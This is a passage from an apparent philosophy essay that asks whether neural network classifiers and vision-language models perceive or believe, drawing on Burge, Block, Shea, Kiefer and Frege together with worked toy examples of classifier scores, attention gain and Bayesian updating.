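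Training gives a network something like a history of selection, but it rewarded accuracy rather than survival, so Burge's objection has less force here than it has for animals. It still has some. Suppose engineers train a network to flag tumours and count a missed tumour as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The network then does best to flag every scan on which the chance of a tumour exceeds 1 in 11, the point where ten times the chance of a tumour equals the chance of no tumour. Most of its flags could be false alarms even though it did exactly what its training rewarded. Whether those flags are inaccurate depends on whether a flag means "tumour" or "worth a second look".

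Training also bears on how a system with no representations could come to have some, which Burge does not try to explain. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, he starts from sensory systems that already have the right connections to their surroundings. A network usually starts from random weights, and engineers can record every step by which it acquires such connections.

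Adams and Maher would still deny that the standard is the network's own. They think that a system represents something in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. We can say that a window should be shut, but the window can't do anything about it. A classifier can't change its behaviour either once training has finished. Its weights did change after errors during training, but a separate program changed them and people supplied the labels.

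Ganson and colleagues take a related distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bacterium that swims away from heat would keep responding the same way even if its sensors came to indicate something else. A rat that has learned to follow white walls to food would stop if the food were no longer there. The classifier responds to pointed ears only because they went with cats in training, just as the rat follows white walls only because they led to food. Since training ended, however, the classifier has been as inflexible as the bacterium.

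In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) deny that activations represent anything in the outside world. Engineers often use the activations of a late layer as a summary of an image for another task. *Rejecting Cognitivism* argues that this makes the activations representations for the engineer, and shows only that they contain relevant material. This is a fair warning against assuming that a network represents whatever a probe can find in it. But it is hard to describe the errors under mismatched lights without saying that the networks got the surface colour wrong. A function acquired in training gives that description a basis independent of how an engineer later uses the activations.

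### Elephant skin and invisible changes

According to *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, people often describe deep networks as the best models of biological vision, partly because they classify photographs accurately. But a network can be accurate while using different features from those people use. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period.

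Later work makes this look less like a general feature of trained vision. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a very large image model, relied on shape 87 per cent of the time. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues criticised tests that set shape against texture. They suppressed one kind of information at a time and concluded that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 depend mainly on local details of shape.

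Suppose a network answers "elephant" when shown the cat with elephant skin. The answer is false if the output stands for elephants and true if it stands for elephant skin. If elephants and their skin always appeared together in the training photographs, we can't tell from the photographs alone which it stands for. We can tell from the labels, because the people who wrote them were naming animals. But nobody labelled the features in the middle layers, and a feature that responds to wrinkled grey skin may be accurate about the skin.

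Adversarial images raise the same problem. These are pictures altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. In an example that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, the answer changed from "panda" at 57.7 per cent to "gibbon" at 99.3 per cent. Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a label's score were just the sum of these numbers times their weights, and the weights had an average size of 0.01, moving every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score would add 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In the two-feature classifier, a gap of only 0.5 separated "cat" from "dog". Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but small changes can accumulate in them similarly.

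"Gibbon" is false by the standard of the labels, but the network may still be responding to something real. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, relabelled each picture with the wrong category, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The faint patterns it learned must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of those categories. An early layer might accurately register a pattern that usually goes with gibbons, and a later layer might then use that pattern to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. This would be more like Reid's counterfeit guinea, which the man sees correctly but takes to be genuine, than like the Müller-Lyer lines.

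### Whether the cat has to be there now

In *Between Perception and Thought*, the philosopher Jacob Beck distinguishes perception from cognition on the grounds that perception depends on a present stimulus. In his example, someone sees red lines on a COVID test and judges that she has COVID. After she throws the test away, she can still make that judgment, but she can no longer see the lines.

Hallucinations complicate this account because they occur without the usual stimulus. A defender can say that perceptual states have the function of depending on a stimulus, and that a hallucination fails to fulfil that function. Thoughts such as "that is red" pose the opposite problem, since a person may be able to have them only while she is looking at the thing. But she can use the concept of red when nothing red is in view, so part of the thought does not depend on the stimulus.

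In an ordinary image classifier, every activation depends on the stimulus, from the earliest features to the final label. The bend in a thermostat's metal strip likewise depends on the current air temperature. So a state's dependence on the stimulus isn't enough to show that it is a perception, though a lack of dependence can rule a state out.

Beck's account is more informative about systems that can also run without a stimulus. A household robot might keep representing a cat that has walked behind the sofa, using activations carried over from earlier video frames. On this account, that representation would belong with memory or thought, even if it had the same content as the state the robot was in while it could see the cat. To avoid confusing the two states, the robot would need some form of reality monitoring.

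### Pictures and sentences

A state could have constancy, be capable of error and depend on the stimulus, and still be a belief. Byrne thinks that ordinary perceptions are like this. An argument from format, meaning the way in which a state is built, would rule it out:

1. Beliefs have propositional form.
2. Perceptions do not.
3. So perceptions are not beliefs.

Something has propositional form if it is built like a claim, such as "the cat is on the sofa", which a thinker can deny or use as a premise. The argument doesn't rely on illusions, so it doesn't depend on whether the woman with the ruler has contradictory beliefs. It also doesn't depend on whether belief requires endorsement. Format is therefore the most important test for deciding whether a network could perceive without believing.

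Ned Block defends the second premise in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). He argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. An iconic representation works like a picture. Part of a photograph of a cat shows part of the cat, and a slightly darker patch shows slightly darker fur. The sentence "the cat is dark" has no part that stands for the cat's left ear, and the word "dark" stays the same however dark the fur is. A concept is a representation that a thinker can use in many different thoughts. Block accepts that cognition affects perception but thinks the two still differ in format.

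Burge also denies that perception is propositional, but he thinks it has more structure than a simple picture does. On his account, a perception singles out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, much as a sentence joins a subject to a predicate. A perceptual attribution has to stay tied to the context in which it singles out that thing, whereas a concept can also occur in a general thought, such as the thought that cats are mammals.

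The early and middle layers of many image networks are picture-like in some ways. In a convolutional network, neighbouring units respond to neighbouring patches of the image, so part of a layer corresponds to part of the scene. The representation of colour varies more. Flachot and colleagues found that their simple convolutional network arranged surface colours along the three dimensions of human colour vision. ResNets also did well at the colour constancy task but represented the colours in a more complex way, so a network can have colour constancy without organising colours as people do.

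Block also relies on experimental evidence. Gross's *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* lists Block's four signatures of perception, which include illusory contours and adaptation. Adaptation is why, for example, a white wall looks greenish after someone stares at a red patch. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, a review of Block's book, asks whether the signatures extend to artificial systems. An ordinary classifier can't adapt, because nothing carries over from one photograph to the next. This might mean that it doesn't perceive, or equally that adaptation is a feature of how brains perceive and not of perception in general.

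Critics have questioned whether format separates perception from cognition. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) argues that large parts of cognition depend on iconic representations. For example, someone might picture a sofa turned on its side to work out whether it will go through a door. Beck makes a similar objection and suggests that Block has found the border between propositional thought and everything below it. That narrower border is enough for the argument about belief, because if beliefs have propositional form and perceptions don't, the two still differ even though mental images also lack that form.

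Green raises a more threatening objection in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, that perception itself contains non-iconic elements. One disputed case is the object file, a representation that tracks an object while its colour or position changes. If vision contains files that combine "this object" with "red", it contains something much closer to a proposition. In *Perception is iconic; cognition is discursive*, a chapter of his book, Block replies that the term "object file" is confusing because it can refer to both perceptual representations without concepts and conceptual ones.

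The first premise is also open to challenge. On most accounts, what a person believes is a proposition, but it doesn't strictly follow that the state in her head is built like a sentence. Some philosophers think beliefs represent the world more like maps do. Byrne could say that a picture-like state is a belief if it plays the role of one. The argument from format is therefore strongest for those who think a belief must have parts that a thinker can recombine in reasoning, because a picture lacks such parts.

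### Whether the label "cat" is a concept

A classifier's final output doesn't seem to be picture-like, even if its middle layers are. It discards a cat's position, size and colour, and very different photographs can produce the same value. It is also named after a human concept.

Philosophers disagree about how people see a cat as a cat. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks that representing things like pianos and teacups as such requires abilities beyond the perceptual system proper. Block holds that people perceive faces and causation, and can do so without concepts. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) argue that people perceive colours and shapes through mental qualities alone, but that seeing a dog as a dog combines these qualities with the kind of concept also used in thought. A common objection is that perception would then respond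 to beliefs more than it does. They reply by appealing to how the qualities and concepts interact. Their view doesn't imply that seeing a dog is just believing one is there, since someone who merely hopes for a dog also uses the concept.

The classifier's label fails Burge's test for a concept. The output can't be part of the thought that cats are mammals, because it occurs only in response to an image and nothing in the network combines it with "mammal". The network can't combine it with "not" either, since a low value for "cat" means only that another label scored higher. Unlike a program that draws a box round each animal, the classifier doesn't pick out which thing in the picture is the cat. Its label is better seen as a category without a concept, similar to what Block believes people have when they perceive faces.

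This can change when the classifier becomes part of a larger system. A vision-language model can produce the word "cat" in response to a photograph and also in a sentence about cats in general. If the same internal state contributes to both, it has some of the flexibility of a concept. Its format is then closer to that of a belief, so the argument from format gives less reason to call it a perception rather than a belief. The argument is strongest for the middle layers, whose states have no obvious description in words.

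### Text as input

A language model without a camera receives only text. If it perceives anything, it must perceive either the text or what the text describes.

Suppose the input is "It is raining in Paris". Someone who reads this sentence in Lyon sees the words and learns about the rain, but she doesn't see the rain. A model that represented the rain wouldn't perceive it either. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, reports an argument he and Mollo made the year before that language models can acquire functions that connect them to the world, so that their representations are correct or incorrect about the things words refer to. Even if they are right, the model would have the same activations if the sentence came from a novel or last year's news, because the activations depend on the words in the input and not on whether it is raining.

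The text is a better candidate for what the model perceives, because it is present and the activations depend on it. But the model receives each token as an exact number, so its input has nothing like the ambiguity of the two cards that return the same light. Burge would probably say that the model registers its input without perceiving it. The example of the converging eyes, however, is a reason not to require ambiguity for perception, and a model can be wrong about the text it receives. A token often covers several letters, and its number doesn't show which ones, so the model may miscount the letters in a word. This error is more like misremembering a spelling than misperceiving a line.

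A model may also represent "It is raining in Paris" and "Il pleut à Paris" in similar ways. The meaning stays the same across these inputs, but unlike size or colour, it is not a property of the surroundings. To read a photograph of a printed page, however, a vision-language model has to recover the letters from pixels whose values change with the lighting and the angle. The case that it perceives these words is therefore stronger than it would be if the same words were given as tokens.

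A language model adds each token it produces to its own input, so its later activations depend partly on what it has just written. If stimulus-dependence, meaning dependence on the present input, were enough for perception, the model would perceive its own written reasoning as well as the user's question, which is an odd result.

The hardest case is text from a sensor. Suppose a program reads a thermometer every second and inserts "The room is at 14 °C" into the model's input. The resulting state represents the present surroundings and comes about through a sensor, so it fits a broad definition of perception. It would be false if the thermometer were broken. But the information reaches the model as a claim, so the case is more like learning a test result from a doctor than seeing the red lines. Even if we call this perception, the argument from format gives us no reason to say that the model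 perceives the temperature without believing it.

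## How instructions and higher layers change what a network represents

Text in a network's input can also be an instruction about another part of that input. If someone gives a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen and asks about the towel, some of the model's internal states may differ from what they would have been if she had asked about the fruit. One could conclude either that these states are like beliefs, which respond to a person's other information, or that the model has no commitments, since a few words can change what it represents. To assess either inference, we need to know what the words change.

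### Four things called "top-down"

Psychology textbooks call processing bottom-up if it depends directly on the stimulus, and top-down if stored knowledge or expectations influence it. Shea, in *Distinguishing Top-Down From Bottom-Up Effects*, points out that this definition is too broad. A visual system that finds the edges of objects by looking for sharp changes in contrast relies on stored information that such changes usually mark edges. Yet psychologists don't count this as top-down, because it is simply how the system works.

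Shea's solution is to separate implicit from explicit information. The rule about edges is implicit because it affects later processing only by producing representations of edges. A representation of where an edge lies is explicit because the system can use it in many ways, such as to recognise an object or guide a hand. A top-down influence must come from an explicit representation that is no closer to the current sensory input than the process it influences. The influence must also stay inside the system, so it doesn't count as top-down if someone's beliefs make her turn her head and she gets a new stimulus.

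Engineers and psychologists use "top-down" for at least four things, and Shea's definition helps to sort them:

- **Weights fixed by past training.** The classifier's weight of 2 from pointed ears to "cat" stores information from earlier photographs, but it has an effect only when an activation passes through it. Shea uses neural networks as his own example of implicit information, so weights are not a top-down influence.
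- **Feedback from later to earlier layers.** This is top-down, because activations are explicit and those in later layers are further from the input. The information doesn't have to be old. It can come from the same photograph a moment earlier.
- **Attention that changes the gain of features.** This is top-down if a goal or a later layer sets the gain, but not if a bright patch in the picture sets it directly. (The operation that engineers call attention in transformers, the standard design for language models, lets parts of an input influence one another, and is not top-down in itself.)
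- **A text instruction that conditions image processing.** The instruction is an input to the model as a whole, but it doesn't come from the photograph, and the model can use its representation of the instruction in many ways. It is therefore top-down relative to the processing of the image.

### Amplifying one feature

The two-feature classifier gave "cat" 0.62 for a photograph that activated pointed ears and a long muzzle equally. Suppose an attention mechanism doubles the gain on the muzzle feature, so that the features change from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The scores are now:

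- cat: 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2
- dog: 0 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3

Softmax turns these scores into 0.27 for "cat" and 0.73 for "dog", and the program prints "dog, 0.73". The photograph and the weights are the same as before. The label switches once the gain rises above about 1.33, because the "dog" score of 1.5 multiplied by the gain then exceeds the "cat" score of 2.

We could describe the classifier as having changed its judgement or as now responding more strongly to muzzles. The output for a single photograph can't show which description is right, because adding 1.5 to the "dog" score, without amplifying anything, would also have given 0.73. We can tell the two changes apart with a photograph that shows pointed ears and no muzzle, with features of (1, 0). Doubling the gain has no effect there, because the muzzle feature is zero, and "cat" still gets 0.88. Adding the constant raises the "dog" score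 to 1.5 and lowers "cat" to 0.62. The constant favours dogs whatever the photograph shows, much like an expectation that most of the pictures will be of dogs, while the gain only amplifies a feature that the photograph already contains.

Whether the amplified feature is inaccurate depends on what it represents. If an activation of 2 stands for a muzzle twice as long, the feature now misrepresents the animal. If any activation above zero means only that a long muzzle is present, the feature is still accurate, and only the label can be wrong.

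### Whether beliefs change what people see

Psychologists disagree about whether something similar happens in people. Shea quotes the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who defines vision as cognitively penetrable if a cognitive or emotional state can change what someone visually experiences while she sees and attends to the same things under the same conditions. By this definition, a belief that only redirects attention does not penetrate perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification*, excluding attention shifts that involve no eye movement is more controversial than excluding bodily movements.

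Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1999 that beliefs cannot affect early vision, the stage that works out properties such as shape and depth. He allowed that they can direct attention before this stage and affect recognition and judgment after it. The Müller-Lyer illusion fits his view well, because the two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. Many philosophers have taken this insulation from belief to be a mark of perception, following Jerry Fodor's account of the senses as modules that process their input without using information from the rest of the mind. Insulation would also explain why looking is a good way to check a belief, since the check would not be independent if the belief could alter what a person saw.

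In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the many experiments that seemed to show that beliefs and desires alter perception, and argued that none made a convincing case. People wearing a heavy backpack, for instance, estimate that a hill is steeper. But when Frank Durgin and colleagues (2009) told people that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the original participants had guessed what the experimenters expected. In another experiment, people holding a wide rod judged a gap to be narrower. Firestone and Scholl had them report its width by adjusting a second gap. If the rod made gaps look narrower, both gaps should have been affected and the effect should have cancelled out. The effect remained, so it probably came from judgment rather than vision.

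Critics such as Gary Lupyan replied that an effect can be perceptual even if it works through attention. If knowledge makes someone attend to colour, and attending to colour changes how her visual system represents it, then knowledge has changed a perceptual representation. The disagreement is partly about words, since Firestone and Scholl do not deny that attention affects what people see, and partly about evidence. Thorsten Hansen and colleagues (2006) asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey, and they made it slightly blue, as though a grey banana looked yellowish to them. Their beliefs about bananas might explain this, but so might a link between shape and colour that their visual systems had learned. In Shea's terms, such a link would be implicit, like a weight, and the experiment would not show a top-down effect.

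Even if Pylyshyn is right about early vision, insulation from belief can't define perception. Shea gives the example of sentences that sound ungrammatical to someone who knows they are grammatical, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Her knowledge doesn't change how the sentence sounds, much as knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal doesn't change how they look. But few people would call working out a sentence's grammar perceiving, and it can start from speech, writing or sign language. We also can't learn much about the cat classifier from the fact that no belief can affect its features, because it has no other part that could hold a belief.

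### Perception as inference

Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, proposed that people unconsciously infer what they perceive from the stimulation of their senses. The same stimulation could have several causes, so the visual system has to combine what reaches the eye with what is likely. Bayes' rule describes how to do this. In its simplest form, it multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

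Suppose a blurred shape is three times as probable if there is a cat in the garden as if there isn't. If the prior probability of a cat is 0.5, the prior odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the shape multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, so there is probably a cat. If the prior probability is 0.1, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The same shape raises them to 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25, so there is still probably no cat.

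Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that this is inference in the ordinary sense. He relies partly on a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski designed in 1983. Each unit is either on or off, and the probability that it is on represents the probability of a hypothesis. Written in logarithms, Bayes' rule adds terms instead of multiplying them, and a unit also adds its inputs. The logarithm of the prior odds becomes a constant built into the unit, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes a weight. For the unlikely cat, the constant is −2.20 and the weight is 1.10. They sum to −1.10, which the unit's activation function converts to a 0.25 probability of being on. The two-label softmax applies the same function to the difference between its scores, so adding the constant to "dog" in the earlier example has the same effect as changing the prior.

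A prior built into a unit is implicit, and by Shea's definition it is not top-down. It becomes top-down when a higher layer supplies it for a particular input, as in predictive processing theories. In these theories, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the errors. If a higher level predicts a brightness of 10 and the input is 14, the error is 4. If the system treats the input as three times as reliable as the prediction, it moves its estimate three quarters of the way from 10 to 14, which gives 13.

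These theories can seem to make perception circular. In an example of Siegel's, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry. This makes his face look angry to her, and she becomes surer that he is. Suppose her prior odds are 3 to 1 and his face is neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Bayes' rule leaves her probability at 0.75. If she then treats the angry look as new evidence with a ratio of 3, she counts her prior twice and reaches odds of 9 to 1, or 0.90, without having learned anything about Jack. A robot would make the same mistake if its planner sent expectations to its vision system and then treated the result as independent evidence. Shea argues that top-down influence need not cause this problem. In predictive processing, for example, only the prediction error is passed back up as evidence, not the prediction itself.

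Known illusions are harder for these theories to explain. The woman with the ruler is almost certain that the lines are equal, and if her visual system combined this knowledge with the input, they should look equal. Kiefer discusses the philosopher Zoe Drayson's suggestion that each level of a hierarchy may depend directly only on its neighbours, which would shield some levels from information elsewhere. He replies that perceptual inference as a whole is not confined to a module, because it spreads across as many levels as it needs. But the more freely information spreads, the harder it is to explain why measuring the lines doesn't change how they look.

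### Two meanings of "belief"

Researchers who use Bayes' rule often call a probability such as 0.25 a "belief", and call changing it "belief updating". In this sense, a belief is a number in a calculation, or whatever physical quantity serves as that number. Designers' use of these terms for a network does not show that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense of taking something to be true.

Kiefer's own account allows inference to start from provisional acceptance as well as from belief, since people can draw inferences from things they merely suppose. Someone could suppose that half the gardens in her street have a cat and work out a probability of 0.75 that the blurred shape is a cat, without believing either claim. Kiefer suggests that supposing might use the same units and weights as believing, perhaps with weaker activity. If so, the inference from shape to cat could be genuine and still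 leave open whether the system believes its conclusion.

A high probability also doesn't show that something is accepted as true. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If giving something a high probability meant accepting it as true, a person would accept that each ticket will lose, and so that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. So even a person's real degree of confidence can differ from outright acceptance. Kiefer uses this puzzle to argue that inference has to take a person's whole view into account.

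Some philosophers think that states in early vision are too isolated to be beliefs. Kiefer discusses Stephen Stich's argument that these states enter into few inferences and that the person usually can't become aware of them. Kiefer replies that some beliefs also have a limited role in inference, and that a state about an edge in one part of the visual field wouldn't be useful for much else anyway. This reply weakens the case for a sharp boundary between early visual states and beliefs, but it gives no positive reason to think that a state representing an edge involves taking anything to be true.

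### Networks with feedback

Most image classifiers pass information only from earlier to later layers. Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, built networks that feed part of their high-level state back in alongside the picture and repeat this over five steps. The networks reduce how much the state changes at each step, which helps them settle. Calhas and Oliveira trained networks with and without feedback on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, then repeated the experiment with increasing amounts of random noise. Without noise, the feedback network classified 41.83 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 36.31 per cent for the ordinary network. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.80 and 26.04 per cent.

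Calhas and Oliveira's feedback network was more accurate than the network without feedback at every noise level, but it lost more accuracy as the noise increased, 14.0 points compared with 10.3. This only partly supports their conclusion that feedback makes recognition more robust to noise. The feedback network also processes each picture several times, so extra computation may account for some of its advantage. The results support the more modest claim that a network can use its own later states to improve its classification of the same picture.

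An older toy example, from *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017), is closer to a change of mind. It used a figure that could be either the letter B or the number 13. The paper reports that the network's upper layers "change their minds" about the label, and that feedback then shifts a lower layer too. In one condition, the upper layer favoured B over 13 by 0.50 to 0.38, and the lower layer did so by 0.43 to 0.40. When the researchers added a printed 13, both layers favoured 13 instead. The feedback therefore altered the representation of the figure as well as the label.

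Feedback that multiplies a network's activations can exaggerate what is in a picture, while feedback that adds to them can also introduce something that isn't there. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues, 2026) models feedback in the brain as a multiplier. It can strengthen a unit that already receives input from below, but it cannot activate a unit that receives none. In the cat classifier, such feedback could turn a short muzzle into strong support for "dog", but it would have no effect on a teapot that activates neither feature. Feedback that instead added 1 to the muzzle feature would give the teapot a "dog" output of 0.82.

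Tugsbayar and colleagues trained networks to identify pictures accompanied by sounds. Some pictures were ambiguous and came with a helpful sound, while others were clear and came with a misleading one, and the input didn't indicate which case applied. Networks wired like the human brain, where hearing sends feedback to vision, learned quickly to ignore misleading sounds but were slower to use helpful ones. When an ambiguous picture came with a sound that didn't match it, they followed the picture from the start of training, while networks with other wiring learned to do so only later. All the designs learned equally well from clear pictures alone, so the difference came from how they combined pictures and sounds.

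These networks treated the same sound differently depending on the picture, as a sensible believer would. But a control network with no top-down feedback was about as accurate as the best version of the brain-like network, which combined multiplying with a weak form of adding. So sensitivity to context doesn't require top-down feedback, let alone belief.

Other designs control the gain more directly. *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025) uses layers of gates that let high-level information strengthen relevant activations and suppress irrelevant ones. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) describes a network that uses its memory of earlier input to help determine what it extracts from a picture, and the resulting attention resembles that of people and monkeys. Both networks are better models of searching for an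 object than of believing that it is present.

### Instructions inside a vision network

Most vision-language models process the picture before the text can affect it, so a question changes how the language model uses the visual features but not the features themselves. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) let text affect the features by inserting new layers into DINOv2, a network trained on pictures alone, while keeping its original weights fixed. Each new layer uses a text prompt to compute an adjustment, multiplies it by a gate and adds it to the visual activations. With the gates at zero, the network is exactly the original DINOv2, and an engineer can gradually increase the text's influence.

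The test used photographs of six kinds of scene, with small objects added by an image editor. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, the network had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The original DINOv2 succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, because its summary of each picture mostly reflected the kitchen. When a prompt described the added object, the new network succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the wrong object, its success rate fell by 48.3 points, to about the level of the original.

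The prompt matters, but this test alone does not show that it has to change the earlier visual features. Ruthardt and colleagues also trained a version in which the text entered only after the last visual layer, and it scored 93.3 per cent. Firestone and Scholl's question about whether an effect in people lies in perception or in later judgment therefore applies to networks too. Adding the text earlier helped more when the network had to tell one particular mug or shoe from others of its kind. Given a detailed description, the network with text inside its layers scored 58.1 out of 100, while the version with text added at the end scored 36.6.

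To see where an instruction changes a network, Ruthardt and colleagues compared the activations in each layer with those of the original network. In DINOv2, the activations stayed close to the original until the last few layers, then changed sharply. In SigLIP, another vision network, they changed most in the middle layers and moved back towards the original at the end. So the layers that an instruction changes most can differ between networks, even when the networks receive it in the same way.

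Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, retrained the vision network itself on about 16.4 million combinations of a picture, a question and an answer. They tested it on pairs of similar pictures that differ in some detail, such as the direction in which an object faces. The retrained network scored 76.3 per cent, compared with 42.0 for the best earlier system and 37.0 for SigLIP, the network they started from. The retraining may have taught the network about such details as well as how to follow instructions, so the gain may not be due to the instructions alone. In one example, a piece of fruit carries a misleading written word, and an instruction to attend to the type of fruit keeps the word from affecting the answer.

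Other methods differ in what the text controls. In *iGVLM* (2026), an instruction adjusts the activations in every block of a vision network whose original weights stay fixed. In *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026), a question also determines how many units of information the network uses to represent the picture. An experimenter who sees only a model's answers can't tell which of these changes has occurred, or whether the visual features have changed at all. The same uncertainty arises when experimenters show a model an illusion and make the instructions increasingly explicit.

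### What adjustability implies about belief

Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, and an instruction often provides none. A state that changes with an instruction may therefore look like a belief, because it responds to other information, without being one. Someone who understood the sentences "This photograph comes from a kennel" and "Look for a dog" would raise her estimate that the photograph shows a dog only after the first, because only the first is a reason to expect one. An engineer could make the cat classifier double the gain on its muzzle feature in response to either sentence, with the same result.

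Ruthardt and colleagues trained a network to mark the part of a picture that a prompt described, by dividing a total of 1 among the picture's patches. Because the shares always add up to 1, this procedure cannot indicate that the object is missing, like the classifier without an output for "neither". It can find something that the user already knows is there, but responding to the prompt in this way is not the same as accepting what the prompt describes.

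If a network's state is easy to adjust, that may be evidence that the state isn't a belief. People can suppose or imagine almost anything on request, but they usually can't believe something just because someone asks them to. A state that a user can switch on and off at will resembles a supposition more than a belief, unless the user's words also give the system a reason to believe what the state represents.

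A system whose representations change with its instructions may still be committed to what it represents. Someone who answers a question about a towel and then one about a piece of fruit represents different things each time, and she may believe both answers. The same is true of a network that identifies a piece of fruit under one instruction and reads the word written on it under another. The two answers are compatible, so the change between them is no evidence that the network lacks commitment to either.

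The change from "cat" to "dog" is different because the two labels compete. But people also reverse their answers to a single question. A juror who changes her verdict after hearing a new witness may have fully believed her original verdict. A reversal counts against commitment mainly when nothing relevant to the question has changed, and even then people sometimes answer a reworded question differently. A fixed answer wouldn't establish commitment either, since a classifier whose gain never changed would give that photograph the same label every time.

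To change its mind, a system must also keep something from before that it can revise. When the gain doubles, the cat classifier computes 0.73 for "dog" from scratch and keeps no trace of its earlier 0.62 for "cat". Calhas and Oliveira's network carries a state from one step to the next, so it can revise an earlier representation. But people's perceptions can change in this way while their beliefs stay the same. A drawing may look like a duck and then like a rabbit to someone who believes throughout that it is a drawing of both.

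## What must be added to a representation to make it a belief

Believing must take something more than representing, because a drawing may look like a duck and then like a rabbit to someone whose beliefs about it never change. The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) distinguished a sentence's content from its assertoric force, which helps to identify what more is needed. The content is what the sentence conveys, and a speaker gives it assertoric force by putting it forward as true. "The cat is at the door" has the same content in a report, in a play and after the word "if", but only the person making the report asserts it.

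### Force and content

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, used the name "the Frege point" for the claim that the same content can occur asserted or unasserted. Ordinary reasoning depends on it. Suppose someone knows that the dog will bark if the cat is at the door, and then learns that the cat is at the door. She can infer that the dog will bark only because the content she now asserts is the same content that occurred unasserted after the "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which a person recites "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" for the sake of the poetry. She utters a complete declarative sentence without asserting anything about a curfew.

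Frege held that a person can grasp a thought without judging it to be true, and that asserting the thought makes her judgement public. A network's "cat" output might correspond to grasping a thought, but something else in the machine would have to correspond to judging it to be true.

Storing the word "true" next to the label wouldn't make it a belief, for a reason Frege gave. "It is true that the cat is at the door" adds to the content of "The cat is at the door" but not to its force, since an actor can say either sentence on stage without asserting it. A stored "true" would matter only if the rest of the program treated records that carried it differently, for instance by using only those records to choose actions. Philosophers sometimes say that a belief is a representation in a person's "belief box". The box is figurative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and a representation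 is in it if it is ready for use in reasoning and in working out how to get what the person wants.

Printing the label isn't enough for belief either. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) note that people can use AI systems to make assertions of their own. A printout of "cat, 0.62" might be the manufacturer's assertion even if nothing in the machine takes it to be true.

Some philosophers now think that Frege separated force from content too sharply. In their view, the clause after "if" has force but lacks the speaker's commitment. This makes little difference to the problem about machines, because we would still need to know what makes a program committed to a content rather than merely processing it.

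### Three machines

Suppose three machines contain the same cat and dog classifier and receive the same photograph, so the network outputs 0.62 for "cat" in each.

- **The printer** prints "cat, 0.62", and nobody ever uses the printout.
- **The robot** keeps an estimate of which animal is at the door, and a planning program uses the estimate to decide what food to put out. The photograph sets the estimate at 0.62 for "cat". A microphone then picks up barking, which is four times as probable if the animal at the door is a dog. (The neighbours also have a dog, so the barking doesn't settle the matter.) By Bayes' rule, the odds of a cat fall from about 1.65 to 1 to about 0.41 to 1. The estimate is now 0.29 for "cat" and 0.71 for "dog", and the robot puts out dog food.
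- **The cat flap** unlocks whenever the output for "cat" is above 0.6.

The barking changes the robot's estimate but not the network's output, which remains 0.62. The robot therefore has two states that might count as beliefs, and a theory may count only one of them.

### A profile of causes and effects

Functionalists think that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that they often have in mind. A person typically comes to believe something when she thinks about other beliefs of hers that clearly imply it, or when she looks at the thing in question in good conditions. If she believes that an action would bring about a result she wants, she typically forms an intention to act. She also typically asserts what she believes when conditions favour sincerity.

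The network's output has the same causes in all three machines, so a functionalist can tell them apart only by its effects. Most of the six features that Quilty-Dunn attributes to beliefs concern effects:

1. A belief has propositional content.
2. It has assertoric force, a mental counterpart of affirming a sentence aloud.
3. It can serve as a premise in inference.
4. Creatures that have language can express it in words.
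5. They characteristically express it by making an assertion.
6. It tends to interact in characteristic ways with desires, emotions, action and memory.

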